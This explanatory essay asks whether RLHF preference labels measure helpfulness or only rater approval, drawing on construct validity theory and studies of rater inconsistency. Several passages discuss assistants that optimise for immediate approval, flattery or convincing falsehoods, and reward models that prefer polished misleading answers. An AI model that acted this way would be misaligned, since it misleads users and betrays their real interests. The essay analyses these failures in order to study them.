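# Do human preference labels measure helpfulness, or only what raters approve of?

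## How preference labels are collected and what makes a measure valid

Developers build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in two stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to continue documents by predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of them. Post-training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. For much of post-training, developers have shown people two answers to the same request, recorded which one each person liked better, and adjusted the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose.

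Each such record is a preference label, and the person who gives it is a rater. Developers train assistants on these labels, and public leaderboards use them to rank assistants. People usually treat the labels as measurements of a quality in the answer, such as its helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. By itself, though, a label is only evidence that a rater reacted favourably to an answer when judging it. This approval surely overlaps with helpfulness, but how much is an open question.

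Psychologists use the theory of construct validity to judge whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, since they must infer qualities they cannot see, such as anxiety or intelligence, from written responses. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this question comes before the better-known dispute over how to combine the preferences of people who disagree, because a developer needs to know what the responses measure before adding them up.

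### From a rater's choice to a trained assistant

Suppose a learner driver asks an assistant how far to stay behind the car in front in the rain. The assistant writes two answers. Answer A recommends a gap of four seconds, double the dry-road figure, and explains in a confident paragraph how to count the seconds using a lamp post. Answer B is a single line recommending two seconds. A rater reads both and picks A.

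Developers often ask raters for more detail than that. In early work on the method by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, raters used an eight-point scale that ran from A being far better to B being far better, with no midpoint for ties. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers still reduce such grades to a binary signal before training, labeling one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected", which discards how strongly the rater felt. "Chosen" means only that the rater picked that answer over the other one on the screen. If both answers had recommended half a second, one of them would still have been labeled "chosen".

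The developer trains a reward model on many thousands of these pairs. The reward model is usually a second language model with an output layer that returns one number for a request and an answer. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) traces this design to two 2022 projects, OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which both trained that layer on pairwise human labels and used its output as the reward.

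The next step is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The assistant writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No rater needs to read these new answers. Each earlier human judgement influences this step only through its small effect on the reward model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the labelled pairs, but they start from the same labels.

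### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to numbers, developers have mostly used a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments in which judges compare items two at a time. It gives every answer a reward, r, and ties the rewards to choices as follows:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. When the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If answer A has a reward of 2.3 and answer B has a reward of 1.2, the difference is 1.1. Since e^−1.1 is about 0.33, and 1 divided by 1.33 is about 0.75, the model predicts that raters will choose A about 75% of the time. A difference of 2.2 raises that to about 90%.

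Only the difference between two rewards matters. Rewards of 10.1 and 9.0 lead to the same 75%, so a reward of 2.3 has no meaning alone, and no zero point separates bad answers from good ones.

Developers know which answers the raters chose, and they use the formula to find the rewards that make those choices most probable. For each pair, training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If A's reward is 1.1 higher than B's, the penalty is about 0.29 when the rater chose A and about 1.39 when the rater chose B. Suppose 100 raters compare the two answers about braking distance and 75 choose A. The odds are then three to one, and the average penalty is lowest when the difference in reward equals the natural logarithm of 3, which is about 1.1.

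The difference in reward is 1.1 regardless of why the 75 chose A. They may have known that wet roads call for a longer gap, or they may have liked the longer answer, the confident tone or the practical touch of the lamp post without knowing whether four seconds was right. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from the same course, lists what a reward model has to combine into one number: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but also tone, format, length, taste, the rater's culture and the interface the rater saw.

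### Paid annotators, leaderboard voters and thumbs-up buttons

Raters work under quite different conditions, and the word "label" hides this.

Developers usually hire paid annotators through a data vendor, and the two firms agree on long written instructions that set priorities and cover awkward cases. Lambert describes a small contract as worth around $500,000, with weekly deliveries for about six weeks, and expects the developer to discard a good part of the early batches while both sides work out what they want. Annotators judge answers as their instructions direct, often for requests that nobody needed answered. Whether the same person should write the request and judge the answers is unsettled. Separating the roles might reduce the bias towards answers that agree with whoever wrote the request, but it makes long conversations hard to label, because the conversation has to continue while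 the rater is choosing.

Visitors to Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, get no such instructions. They see answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. The votes produce a ranking of models that the industry watches closely. By Lambert's account, Arena reached an annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to companies.

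Labels also come from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons inside products. Users rate one answer on its own, and only those who press a button leave a label. Some products also occasionally show two answers side by side and ask which is better. Lambert reproduces a pair from ChatGPT in which the two answers had nearly the same content, so the choice can hardly have depended on a large difference in substance. Companies may train on such data or only use it to compare versions of a model, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

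An annotator working through a checklist, a curious visitor trying out two models and a customer who wants a recipe may all prefer the same answer for unrelated reasons. Evidence about one group's labels may therefore not apply to another's.

### What human labels do in 2026

Human raters are now one of several sources of reward. When software can check an answer, as with a mathematics problem that has a known solution or a program that must pass tests, developers can reward correctness without using raters. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that someone still has to decide whether style and length should also earn reward. For open-ended requests, many developers now use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer. A language model judges the answer on each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one score. AI judges can also replace raters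 in comparing two answers, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a model report that NVIDIA published in June 2026, describes its mix of training methods in unusual detail. The developers trained more than ten specialised teacher models and then distilled their skills into one assistant. The teacher for chat learned through RLHF, while others learned from software tests, worked examples, or a mixture of automatic checks and AI judges. The teacher for instruction-following and factuality also got some RLHF data, to preserve the quality of its answers and their fit with human preferences while it trained on narrower tasks. Human preference is one of many training signals in this pipeline, and it matters most in ordinary conversation, where there is no answer key.

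NVIDIA's newer reward models are generative. Given two answers, the model writes out their strengths and weaknesses, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them, as *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such models generalised better than Bradley-Terry ones. Generative reward models still learn from human judgments. Nemotron 3 Nano's was trained on human annotations from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 collection, a subset of Arena votes and some synthetic safety examples. The report calls the target rankings and helpfulness scores "ground-truth". Calling them that assumes the labels measure helpfulness, which needs evidence. When NVIDIA trained the chat teacher for Nemotron 3 Ultra, it used only the overall score as the reward, not the written reasoning.

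Rubrics and AI judges often depend on preference data too. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses pairwise preferences to train both the program that writes the rubric and the judge that applies it, and rewards the judge for picking the answer labeled as preferred. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) combines a reward based on human preferences with rewards for format and for quality as rated by an AI judge, and finds that the human-preference reward contributes most of the improvement.

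AI labels are attractive mainly because they cost less than human ones. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines an AI judge as biased whenever its probability of preferring an answer differs from that of human raters. By that definition, an AI judge that copied every weakness of human raters would count as unbiased.

Companies have not disclosed how much weight human labels carry in the leading commercial assistants. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, Anthropic mentions workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data from reinforcement learning among its sources. Neither document quantifies the role of human labels. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose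 little about it. Lambert treats the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models as unknown.

### What it takes for a score to measure something

Suppose a driving school asks pupils to rate each lesson from one to five stars, and the owner treats each instructor's average rating as a measure of how well they teach.

A driving instructor's teaching skill is a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly. The star ratings are one indicator of it. Others are the verdict of a colleague in the back seat, the share of pupils who pass their test at the first attempt, and the accidents those pupils have in their first year on the road. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed construct validation for such qualities. They wrote that an investigator needs it whenever no available measure is entirely adequate to define the quality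 in question.

Cronbach and Meehl's method is to work out what else should be true if the interpretation is right, and then check whether it is. If the stars reflect teaching skill, pupils of five-star instructors should need fewer lessons and cope better at junctions they have never practised. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations a nomological network. When a prediction fails, the problem may be the stars, the owner's theory of good teaching, or the way the study was done, so one failure rarely settles much, though repeated failures do count against the claim.

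Validity theory was developed for tests of people, but it can also be applied to an AI assistant's answers. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick extended it to any systematic scoring of people, groups, situations or objects, and gave the quality of artistic products as one example.

**Reliability** is the easiest property to check. A pupil's rating is reliable if the pupil gives the same lesson the same number of stars a week later. Agreement between two pupils who shared the lesson is similar evidence. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity on a continuum, with reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a quality and validity as agreement between two very different ways. A charming instructor who teaches badly could get five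 stars from every pupil every week, and those ratings would be highly reliable. Similarly, when two raters agree about a pair of AI answers, they show that the judgement is repeatable, but both could still be responding to the length of the answer.

**Convergent validity** therefore needs methods that do not share the same weaknesses. If the instructor's star ratings agree with the judgments of both the colleague in the back seat and an examiner who has never met the instructor, charm is a less likely explanation for the agreement.

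**Discriminant validity** is evidence that a measure can be distinguished from measures of other things. Suppose the school asks for separate stars for teaching and for friendliness. If the two always rise and fall together, the owner has no reason to think the teaching stars measure anything different from friendliness. Campbell and Fiske found this pattern throughout the psychology of their day. In data from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of the same classmates' honesty (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). The courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. That test was very unreliable, which explains part of the low figure, but the contrast is still stark. One familiar cause is the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgements of separate qualities. Campbell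 and Fiske trace its discovery to Edward Thorndike, who in 1920 thought it unreasonable that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices should correlate at 0.63.

**Criterion evidence** compares the scores with an independent measure of what one cares about. The school might check stars against the pass rate, or against accidents a year later. The criterion can also be wrong, since examiners make mistakes and another driver may have caused the accident. Cronbach and Meehl use the thermometer to show that people can even come to trust a measure more than the criterion they first checked it against. People first trusted the mercury column because it roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch. They stopped checking it by hand because it was much more consistent than touch and fitted physical theory much better. Human judgement can therefore be a reasonable starting point for a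 measure without being the final test of whether it works.

This evidence can rarely be combined into a single coefficient, but it can set bounds. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If the stars correlate at 0.40 with how much pupils like the instructor as a person, and the owner's definition of teaching skill excludes likeability, then at least 16% of the reliable variation in the stars is irrelevant to teaching skill. If the stars also correlate at 0.60 with how well pupils drive on an unfamiliar road, that suggests at least 36% of the variation reflects teaching skill. The true share would then be between 36% and 84%. The lower bound is tentative, because driving on an unfamiliar road may also depend on things unrelated to the instructor. These figures come from Cronbach and Meehl's example of a creativity test.

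### Two ways for a measure to go wrong

Messick divided threats to validity into two kinds. Construct underrepresentation means that a measure is too narrow and misses part of the quality it is meant to measure. For example, pupils who rate a driving lesson as soon as it ends don't yet know how they will drive at night or on ice, so their star ratings can't show whether the teaching lasted. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the quality affects the scores, such as a comfortable car, a well-timed joke or a sunny afternoon. Messick thought that all measures have both problems to some extent.

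What counts as irrelevant depends on how one defines the construct, which Messick called a tricky and contentious matter. For example, patience might be part of teaching skill or just something pupils enjoy, but a nervous beginner may learn nothing from an impatient expert. Similarly, a warm tone in an AI answer could be decoration, but it could also be the reason a worried user reads to the end.

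The purpose of the measurement matters just as much. In Messick's example, a test of subject knowledge uses such difficult prose that poor readers score low. The test is unfair to them as a measure of knowledge, but the same scores may serve well to predict success in work that requires both the knowledge and the reading. Cronbach and Meehl had written earlier, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The driving school's stars could be an excellent guide to which instructor new customers will want to book but a poor guide to which one produces safe drivers. Validity is also a matter of degree, as Messick (1990) insisted in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, and new findings can raise or lower it.

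The question "are preference labels valid?" is therefore incomplete until someone names the use.

| Use of the labels | What a label has to indicate | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which answer similar raters will pick | Approval among those raters | Fresh choices by the same kind of rater |
| Ranking assistants by their appeal to the public | Approval among the wider public | Votes from people who do not visit leaderboards |
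| Training an assistant to be more helpful | Benefit to the person who asked | Independent checks of correctness, or later outcomes |

Developers routinely collect the kind of evidence in the top row. They test a reward model by how often it picks the same answer as the rater in pairs it has not seen, a figure that Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy". A high score means the model predicts raters' choices well, but it is not direct evidence for the bottom row, because the test only compares the model's choices with more choices by raters.

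People need to agree on what a word means before they can agree on evidence for the bottom row. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. A study that convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness can convince the other that it does not. Helpfulness has the same problem. Suppose a developer calls an answer helpful when the user is pleased with it, and a critic calls it helpful when the user ends up better off. They could examine the same labels and correlations and reach opposite conclusions about whether the labels measure helpfulness, and each would be correct by their own definition.

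## What helpfulness could mean apart from what raters prefer

A developer can check whether labels measure helpfulness only if "helpful" means something other than "preferred by raters". Otherwise the check compares the labels with themselves. Most of the field took its vocabulary from three papers from 2021 and 2022, which differ in how far they define "helpful" by raters' judgments.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

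Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic chose the words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" partly because they were easy to remember (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021). In their account, a helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, answers concisely, asks for missing details and redirects a badly conceived request, such as one for building a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information and is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless assistant avoids giving offence, refuses to help with dangerous acts and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences.

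In an appendix, Askell and colleagues went further and equated helpfulness with trying to do what is in people's best interests. A preference label could fail to match this definition. A rater who picks a pleasant falsehood as the more helpful answer has made a mistake, because being misled is rarely in anyone's interest. But Askell and colleagues left open what interests consist of, listing preferences, idealised preferences, wellbeing and ethical rankings of outcomes as possibilities.

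Four months later, another Anthropic team published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), for which they mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Raters wrote their own requests, saw two answers and picked the more helpful and honest one. At one point about 20 people were producing roughly 80% of the data. The researchers decided whom to keep by reading raters' conversations for sophistication and variety, without checking how they labelled. "Helpful" in this dataset therefore largely meant what a few dozen fluent writers took it to mean.

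Raters did have some guidance. The expanded instructions compared a good assistant to a friend or an expert, and noted that a person in a difficult situation might need empathy while someone with a practical question wants a concise reply. Raters also read that lying isn't helpful and that they should be suspicious of web links and statistics. In one worked example, a person with a cat asks how to introduce a new dog. A bad answer recommends feeding the animals side by side at every meal and supports this with an invented statistic about pet owners. A good one recommends a slow, controlled introduction and a safe space for each animal.

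Bai and colleagues had not expected raters to check facts much, and they found that raters often preferred answers with dead links, which one click would have exposed. When the researchers labelled about 320 pairs themselves, they agreed with the raters around 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Hard pairs and carelessness may explain part of the disagreement, and different ideas of helpfulness probably explain some of it too. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Each rater could be consistent, so asking them again would not reveal the problem. If raters only read the word differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions, whereas personalising the assistant might be the remedy if raters have different values.

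OpenAI gave its raters fuller definitions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called an answer helpful if it followed the user's intention and helped with the task, which included answering the question the user meant to ask. They measured truthfulness instead of honesty, because honesty depends on what the model believes and nobody could observe that directly. They first had raters mark answers as potentially harmful, but dropped the question because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the text.

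Raters' priorities also changed between stages. They put helpfulness to the user above truth and harmlessness when labelling training data, but put truth and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluations. The stated reason was that "this is what we really care about". If one answer is more useful to the user and another is more truthful, a rater who followed the instructions could choose the useful one when labelling training data and the truthful one in the evaluation, and both labels would be correct because they measure different things.

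Instructions to raters can also have side effects. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward humility about uncertain matters. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. They suspected that raters had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned to reward it too.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic define the aim in 2026

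OpenAI organises its current Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, October 2026). Helpfulness is not one of them, and the closest is faithfulness to intent, which OpenAI describes as understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them (statement carried by Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

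*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces passages in which OpenAI warns that a model optimising for "immediate approval" fails users in cases they did not anticipate, and that a model privately deciding what someone really wants undermines their agency. OpenAI says the model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. For example, someone about to send an angry email might regret it later, so the assistant can mention this but leave the decision to the user.

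*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the values and behaviour it intends for its model, distinguishes helpfulness from "pleasing the user". It lists five things for Claude to attend to, which a request to fix a bug can illustrate. The user's immediate desire is to have the bug fixed. Their final goal is a program that works, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices. They also have unspoken standards, such as staying in the same programming language. Claude should respect their autonomy by fixing the bug their way, even if it has voiced doubts about it. It should also attend to their wellbeing, for example if they mention that their boss will fire them if the code fails.

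The companies differ most on that last item. Anthropic counts a user's long-term flourishing as part of helpfulness, whereas OpenAI starts from what the user intends and treats care as a separate value. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of the social good, it would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level. The difference may be small in practice, since Anthropic also warns against paternalism.

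A rater comparing two bug fixes can see whether each one addresses the request and keeps to the same language. The rater can't tell whether the program works without testing it, and can't yet know whether the user will be glad in six months that Claude wrote the code for them. Claude's constitution accepts reliance on the assistant if the person would endorse it on reflection, which no quick comparison can establish. By both companies' definitions of helpfulness, then, a label given on first reading suffers from construct underrepresentation, meaning that it leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure.

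### Is preference the target itself?

One option is to define helpfulness as being preferred, in which case a label cannot be wrong about it. The best argument for this definition is that somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer for a person, and that person has a better claim to do so than a software company. If a user likes one birthday poem more than another, no expert can point to a further fact that shows the other poem was more helpful.

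The pet owner is a harder case. Suppose they choose the answer with the statistic, then learn that the statistic was invented and the advice is wrong, and say they would now pick the other answer. A defender of the definition could hold that both choices were correct when the owner made them, but then an assistant that produces convincing falsehoods is perfectly helpful until users find out. Or the defender could hold that the later choice counts for more, which implies that the first label was wrong about something and raises the question of how often labels are wrong. The second position is more plausible, because the owner chose the answer as a means to peace between the animals.

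A better version of the view defines helpfulness by informed preference, meaning what the person would choose if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. The person's own judgment is still the standard, but they would no longer prefer the answer with the invented statistic. This resembles OpenAI's appeal to how users might respond to relevant information and Anthropic's test of whether people would endorse something on reflection.

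Informed preference is a reasonable target, but nobody can observe it directly. It is a construct, and a label given without checking the facts is one indicator of it, so we still have to ask whether the label is a valid measure. The concept is also somewhat vague. An owner who spent a month reading about animal behaviour might come to care about different things, and it is unclear whether that much reading should count. Where no fact would change the choice, as with the poem, actual and informed preference are the same, and the simple definition works well enough.

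A rater's preference may also differ from the user's. InstructGPT's raters had not written most of the requests they judged, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a rater might misread what the user intended. They described their model as aligned to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and themselves, and did not claim that this was the right group to align it to. So even if helpfulness is defined as the user's raw preference, we need evidence that a rater's choice is a good guide to it.

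Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject preference as the target. They argue that raters typically judge whether an answer meets a standard suited to the task, rather than report what they would want as users, just as a dog show judge can assess a breed they would never keep. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) restates the argument and calls these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. On this account, any preference in the label derives from the standard, and a model can learn an approximation of that standard from the labels. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant.

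Anthropic's harmlessness data fit this description closely. Raters tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and then chose the more harmful of two answers. Their labels recorded which answer they judged more harmful, not which they wanted, and the developers used those labels to train the assistant away from the chosen answers.

One reply is that someone still has to decide what a good assistant is. People disagree about whether it should comfort users or correct them, and whether it should do a student's homework or make the student try first. The obvious way to settle this, asking people what they want from assistants, relies on preferences again, though about assistants in general rather than particular responses. If developers decide alone, they make the moral judgments that OpenAI says it wants to avoid.

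This reply is a reason not to drop preferences altogether, but it gives little support to the idea that labels are correct by definition. Public preference may set the standard, but an individual can still misjudge whether something meets it. For example, drivers can decide together that they want safe brakes, and one of them can still be delighted with a repair that leaves the brakes unsafe.

### Helpfulness with noise

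Most developers would probably say that preference labels are imperfect indicators of helpfulness. People can usually tell whether an answer addresses their question, and their mistakes should average out over many labels.

Results from InstructGPT suggest that raters' choices carried information about truth, even though the raters had put helpfulness above truth when they labelled the training data. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it was built from, about 85% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether a model gives true answers, InstructGPT was truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, it made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This evidence is not clean, because raters had also written model answers for an earlier stage of training, and raters judged which summaries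 contained made-up information.

Averaging also has a limit, which a little algebra makes clear. Suppose a rater's score for an answer is

score = h + b + e

where h is the answer's helpfulness, b is an error that all raters share, and e is an error peculiar to one rater on one occasion. If the individual errors are independent and average zero, pooling n raters shrinks their typical size by a factor of √n. With 100 raters it falls to a tenth. The shared error b stays exactly where it was. If most raters are impressed by links they never click, hiring more of them only makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

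Bai and colleagues found a possible sign of shared error when they tested their reward model on pairs of answers that researchers had already judged. The model matched their choice on 86% of the pairs. In all three of its confident mistakes, it scored a polished but misleading answer higher than one that admitted ignorance. However, the researchers had written at least the worst of these misleading answers themselves, and it may have been unlike anything in the training data.

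### Approval as a separate quality

If the shared error is large and has identifiable causes, it is more than noise, and the label may be a good measure of approval rather than helpfulness. Approval is a real psychological reaction, and it could have causes unrelated to whether an answer helps, such as flattery or a reassuring tone. It could also affect what users do next. A user who feels good about an answer may trust the assistant more and use it again, whether or not the advice worked.

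The best argument for this reading is that companies and users can want different things from an answer. Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a business customer who wants a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform, which is not necessarily what those people want. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic similarly warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment, and lists flattery among the things people recognise as corrosive. Neither source has data on how flattery affects labels, so they give reasons to look for a separate construct but do not prove that one exists.

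It is hard to tell from everyday data whether labels measure approval or measure helpfulness with some noise, because a clear, correct answer is usually also the more pleasing one. Pairs of answers are more informative when the more pleasing answer is not the more useful one.

### No stable attitude

All the readings so far assume that the rater had a reaction worth recording, but Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that this is always true. Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Raters face a similar pressure when they have to score a routine greeting. In other cases people form a preference on the spot from whatever seems salient. They may pick one option in a direct comparison but give the other a higher score on a numerical scale.

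Supporters of preference data can answer part of this well. A rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference of known strength, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be defensible, but object that the same 75% could come from a rater who tends to pick whichever answer appears first, in a task that showed A first three times out of four. They also accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, so their objection is strongest for close calls and contested values.

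### What each reading predicts

More than one reading may be right, since a rater needs quite different skills to judge a birthday poem, a bug fix and an answer to a political question. But within one kind of request, the readings lead to different expectations. The table uses the simple version of preference as the target, which doesn't require the person to be informed.

| Reading of the label | Repeated judgements | Irrelevant features | Separate qualities | Later outcomes |
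|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference is the target | No prediction; a changed choice is a changed target | Nothing that sways the choice is irrelevant | No need for raters to tell them apart | No bearing on whether the label was right |
| Noisy indicator of helpfulness | Mostly agree, and pooling improves them | Small effects that largely cancel out | Raters can tell accuracy from tone | Users do better with preferred answers |
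| Measure of approval | Agree, perhaps very well | Flattery and tone push choices in a consistent direction | Ratings of accuracy rise with liking | Labels predict trust and return visits better than benefit |
| No stable attitude | Often change, especially on close calls | Order and wording can decide the choice | Ratings form no stable pattern | Labels predict little of anything |

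## Whether raters have stable judgements to report

Raters who have no settled view of an answer should often change their verdict when asked again. Developers rarely find out whether they do, because most preference datasets hold only one judgement from each person on each answer. Survey researchers have studied how people respond to repeated questions for about sixty years, and Ghafouri and colleagues take from their work three reasons why a reply may not reflect an attitude the person holds.

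### Non-attitudes, constructed preferences and ambiguous words

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave answers that were barely related. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. One sign of them is that results shift dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. A tie button in a preference task records a judgement that two answers are equally good, so it is not quite the same as "I don't know".

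The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking of their options, so they construct a preference while answering. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. A constructed preference still partly reflects what the person cares about, but it may change with the wording or setting.

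People can also have firm views but understand the question differently, as raters do with the word "helpful". Detecting that takes separate tests of how different groups understand the words.

### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for cases in which one person had scored two similar items. In PRISM, people scored answers from AI models on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used sentence embeddings, which turn text into lists of numbers, to find prompts with similar meanings. They called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a person's scores. By that rule, 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

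Some of the examples are hard to dismiss. When a user typed "Hello" and the assistant replied with a friendly offer of help, one person scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. An accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure-hunting game, got 89 and 15 from the same rater.

The researchers then took the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical and sorted them by hand. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs of confusion or carelessness, and one as a real but unsettled view. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, but this isn't an independent finding, because they decided partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content.

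The headline figures for PRISM are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they seem. The search matched pairs by prompt, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs also had the same answer. The other 71 were scores for different answers, which a good rater should often score differently. The 44 strict cases avoid this problem, but they include only inconsistent pairs, so they can't be used to estimate how often people change their minds.

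Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, far above the overall rate of 19.9%. This gap is more likely to arise because the two figures come from different pools of pairs than because a few consistent raters contributed most of the pairs. An appendix lists 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent. If that larger pool also matches prompts but not answers, many of its "inconsistencies" are raters telling a good answer from a bad one. The 56.4% is therefore poor evidence that a typical rater contradicts themselves more than half the time.

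In PluriHarms, all 673 observations come from just seven pairs of requests. In four of those pairs, the two requests differ in substance. For example, one is about how a school records grades, and the other is about what personal details the school keeps about pupils. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater gave a higher score to the request that the researchers considered more harmful.

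The other three pairs provide cleaner evidence because each asks for the same thing in different words. In 70.8% of 281 comparisons, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other, and in 16.7% they differed by more than 30. Two of these pairs show different kinds of error. When the requests concerned reverse-engineering an app to find security flaws, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the average barely changed, from 48.2 to 49.3, so pooling would remove most of that error. When the requests concerned overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, one person went from 100 to 0 and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7, a shift that pooling would not remove. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and raters may have thought "ignoring alarms" more reckless than maximising "power output".

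The most striking claim is that removing the less consistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, which suggests inconsistency pushes verdicts towards leniency. But this analysis measures inconsistency differently, by comparing how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. A careful rater who scores a trivial privacy question at 20 and a serious one at 80 will look less consistent than someone who gives both 90.

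The 18.6% is also hard to trace. In an appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. Verdicts flipped for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Neither count obviously matches 18.6%, and with only five raters some verdicts will flip by chance. Most raters' scores also varied less within a theme than random grouping would predict, which is evidence against the scores being mostly noise.

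### Can better statistics deal with the problem?

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that there are statistical tools for handling unreliable raters, such as giving each rater their own noise level in the Bradley-Terry model. But they argue that one noise setting can't separate people with no view from people whose view depends on the wording. Developers should discard a greeting score that reflects no view, but they can still learn from a wording-dependent view if they keep the wording fixed.

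Inattention is a simpler explanation for the inconsistencies. The researchers respond that they persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and that they varied with wording and content. This only partly answers the objection, because someone can pass an attention check and still answer carelessly on repetitive items such as greetings. The researchers estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. They also concede that nobody knows how common the problem is in the data companies use, or whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

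The idea that errors average out has some experimental support. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data after swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some pairs. Swapping a random 10% reduced accuracy on untouched test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, but swapping the 30% with the smallest difference in reward removed almost all of the signal. Raters probably waver most on close pairs like these, but Wu reversed every one of them, while a rater who guesses would still get about half right.

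### Asking people to choose again

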